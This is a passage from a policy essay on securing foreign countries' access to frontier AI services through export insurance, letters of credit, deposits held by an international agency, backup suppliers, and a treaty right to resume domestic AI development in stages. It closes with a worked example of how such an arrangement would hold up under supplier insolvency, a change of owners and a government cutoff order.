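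Export insurance can cover decisions by the exporter's own government, but it protects the seller. UK Export Finance's *Specimen single contract Export Insurance Policy* pays a British exporter 95 percent of its costs if an official cancels an export licence. It doesn't pay if the government refuses a licence that the contract already needed when the parties signed it. The buyer gets nothing directly, but the policy still pays if the contract requires the exporter to refund the buyer's advance payments after a British licence is cancelled. With similar cover, an AI supplier could agree to such refunds at little risk to itself.

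Private insurers also cover buyers. Canopius' *Credit & Political Risk Insurance* lists cover for non-delivery by a government or a company. MSIG USA's *Political Risk and Contract Frustration Insurance* can cover cancelled export licences, but only up to $50 million per policy. That would nearly cover one ministry's losses, while a country with losses of $3 billion would need 60 such policies.

The price could also be high. At a 10 percent yearly risk, insuring $60 million costs at least $6 million a year, on top of the $10 million the ministry pays for access. A single order from Washington could produce claims from every insured country on the same day, so an insurer can't spread this risk across countries the way it spreads the risk of fires across cities.

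An insurer may also dispute the claim. When Russia banned the export of foreign aircraft in March 2022, the aircraft's owners had to sue their insurers. According to *War and Political Risk* (Swain, 2026), the court held that the ban was a government act covered by the insurance, and that whether the policy wording applied depended more on what had happened in practice than on formal legislation. The judgment came more than three years after the ban. A policy for AI access should expressly cover informal government requests, since they leave less evidence than a published order.

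The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the World Bank Group's political-risk insurer, generally pays under its *Breach of Contract* cover only after an investor has won an arbitration award that the government doesn't pay, or after the government has obstructed the arbitration. MIGA requires no award when a government misses a payment that it promised unconditionally and irrevocably. A home state should therefore promise a fixed sum for each day that access is interrupted, with no need to prove a breach or calculate the harm. Under its current rules, MIGA couldn't insure such a promise if the United States were the one paying, because it covers only investments into developing member countries (MIGA 2017).

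A standby letter of credit avoids much of the argument over whether payment is due. A bank promises to pay a fixed sum when it receives a specified document, such as a certificate from an international monitor that service has stopped for ten days. The bank generally has to pay even if the supplier is insolvent, so the beneficiary doesn't have to wait with the supplier's other creditors. At a hypothetical fee of 1 percent, a letter for $60 million would cost $600,000 a year. It is cheaper than insurance because the supplier has to repay the bank. A supplier would resist providing a letter that an order from its own government could trigger, so its home state should provide separate money to cover stoppages it orders. The bank should be outside that state.

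### A right to start building again

The treaty could also release the beneficiary from its promise not to develop frontier AI if its access is interrupted for a specified period, perhaps 60 days. India's undefined "corrective measures" show why the treaty should specify exactly what the state may then do.

This right costs almost nothing to grant but would be expensive to use. Leicht told Reed that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build frontier models. Few beneficiary states could pay even a tenth of that. These states would also need chips, so the right is worth little unless the countries that make chips and chip equipment promise to export them.

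The treaty's other members worry that a state could join, use its membership to build capacity, provoke an interruption and then leave with a head start. The draft-treaty commentary in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises this danger for chip factories, which can supply chips for many years after a state withdraws. It therefore suggests stricter limits on manufacturing equipment than on chips.

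Resuming in stages would help with both problems. After 60 days without access, the state could hire researchers, order chips and train models up to an agreed size. After 180 days, the size limit would end. If access returned, the state would freeze the programme and keep the equipment under inspection, so it would lose less time in a second interruption. The home state would have a reason to end a dispute before day 180, while restoring access could still prevent a rival frontier programme.

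For a later stage of AI development, Forethought suggests a much faster deterrent, in which allies could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. Such a threat might work immediately, but it could also turn a dispute about a service into a war, and the United States would have strong reasons to refuse such an arrangement.

### One complete arrangement

Suppose the country of five million people pays $100 million a year for access. Supplier A, under home state A, has the best models. Supplier B, under home state B, is about seven months behind. An international agency runs the inspections. The terms could be:

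1. Supplier A provides every model it sells to domestic customers, on the same day and with the same safeguards. It gives two years' notice before leaving, and anyone who buys the company takes over the contract.
2. Home state A consents in advance. It may suspend a model for 30 days if it shows its evidence to an expert panel, and for longer only if the panel agrees. It may not suspend the previous generation of models.
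3. Supplier B always handles a fifth of the country's workload and can take on the rest within 30 days. Home state B gives the same consent.
4. Supplier A installs each new model within 60 days in a secured data centre in the country, with chips for another fifth of the workload. The agency holds the keys and must honour a permitted suspension.
5. If supplier A fails or leaves, home state A finds a domestic replacement within 60 days.
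6. Supplier A provides a $200 million letter of credit from a bank outside home state A. The bank pays once the agency certifies ten days without service for any reason except a government order.
7. Home state A deposits $200 million with the agency, which pays the country $5 million for each day that an order exceeds its permitted length.
8. After 60 days without a current model from home state A, not counting permitted suspensions, the country may resume development in stages.

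With invented prices, the extras cost the country $52 million a year: $15 million for local chips, $10 million for security, $20 million for supplier B's spare capacity, $5 million for the agency and $2 million for the letter of credit. That is about half as much again as the access itself.

Suppose first that supplier A files for bankruptcy and, some months later, rejects the contract because the treaty price is too low. On the morning of the rejection, the country can still run two-fifths of its normal workload, one-fifth through supplier B and one-fifth on the local copy. The bank pays $200 million after the agency issues its certificate. Supplier B takes over the remaining three-fifths by day 30 if it can find about 1,680 more chips, and home state A has until day 60 to provide a replacement with better models. The arrangement works well if only supplier A has failed. If investors have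 abandoned the whole industry, supplier B may also be short of money, and home state A may have no healthy company to offer.

If new owners of supplier A want to stop serving small countries, they owe two years' notice. If they leave sooner, the country gets the same money and the same replacement as after an insolvency, and it is better placed this time because home state A's other companies are still healthy. It would be harder to deal with owners who kept the service running but gave the country slower answers than domestic customers get. The agency could detect this by sending the same questions to both services every week, but the letter of credit would never pay out unless the treaty defined how large a difference counts as a failure.

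In the last case, home state A orders supplier A on a Friday evening to stop serving all foreigners. If state A keeps to the treaty, the country loses the newest model for 30 days and continues with the previous one, much as users fell back on Opus 4.8 in June 2026. The local site also switches to the previous model because the agency suspends the newest model's key, and most people would notice little change.

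The order could also break the treaty. Home state A might cut off the older models as well, ignore the panel and threaten to prosecute any engineer who helps the local site. The agency would keep the local copy running with its own keys, and supplier B would start to take over the rest. From day 31 the country would receive $5 million a day, until the deposit ran out on day 70. The country could start to resume development on day 90. By then it would be buying most of its AI from home state B, which would know that the country had no other supplier to turn to.
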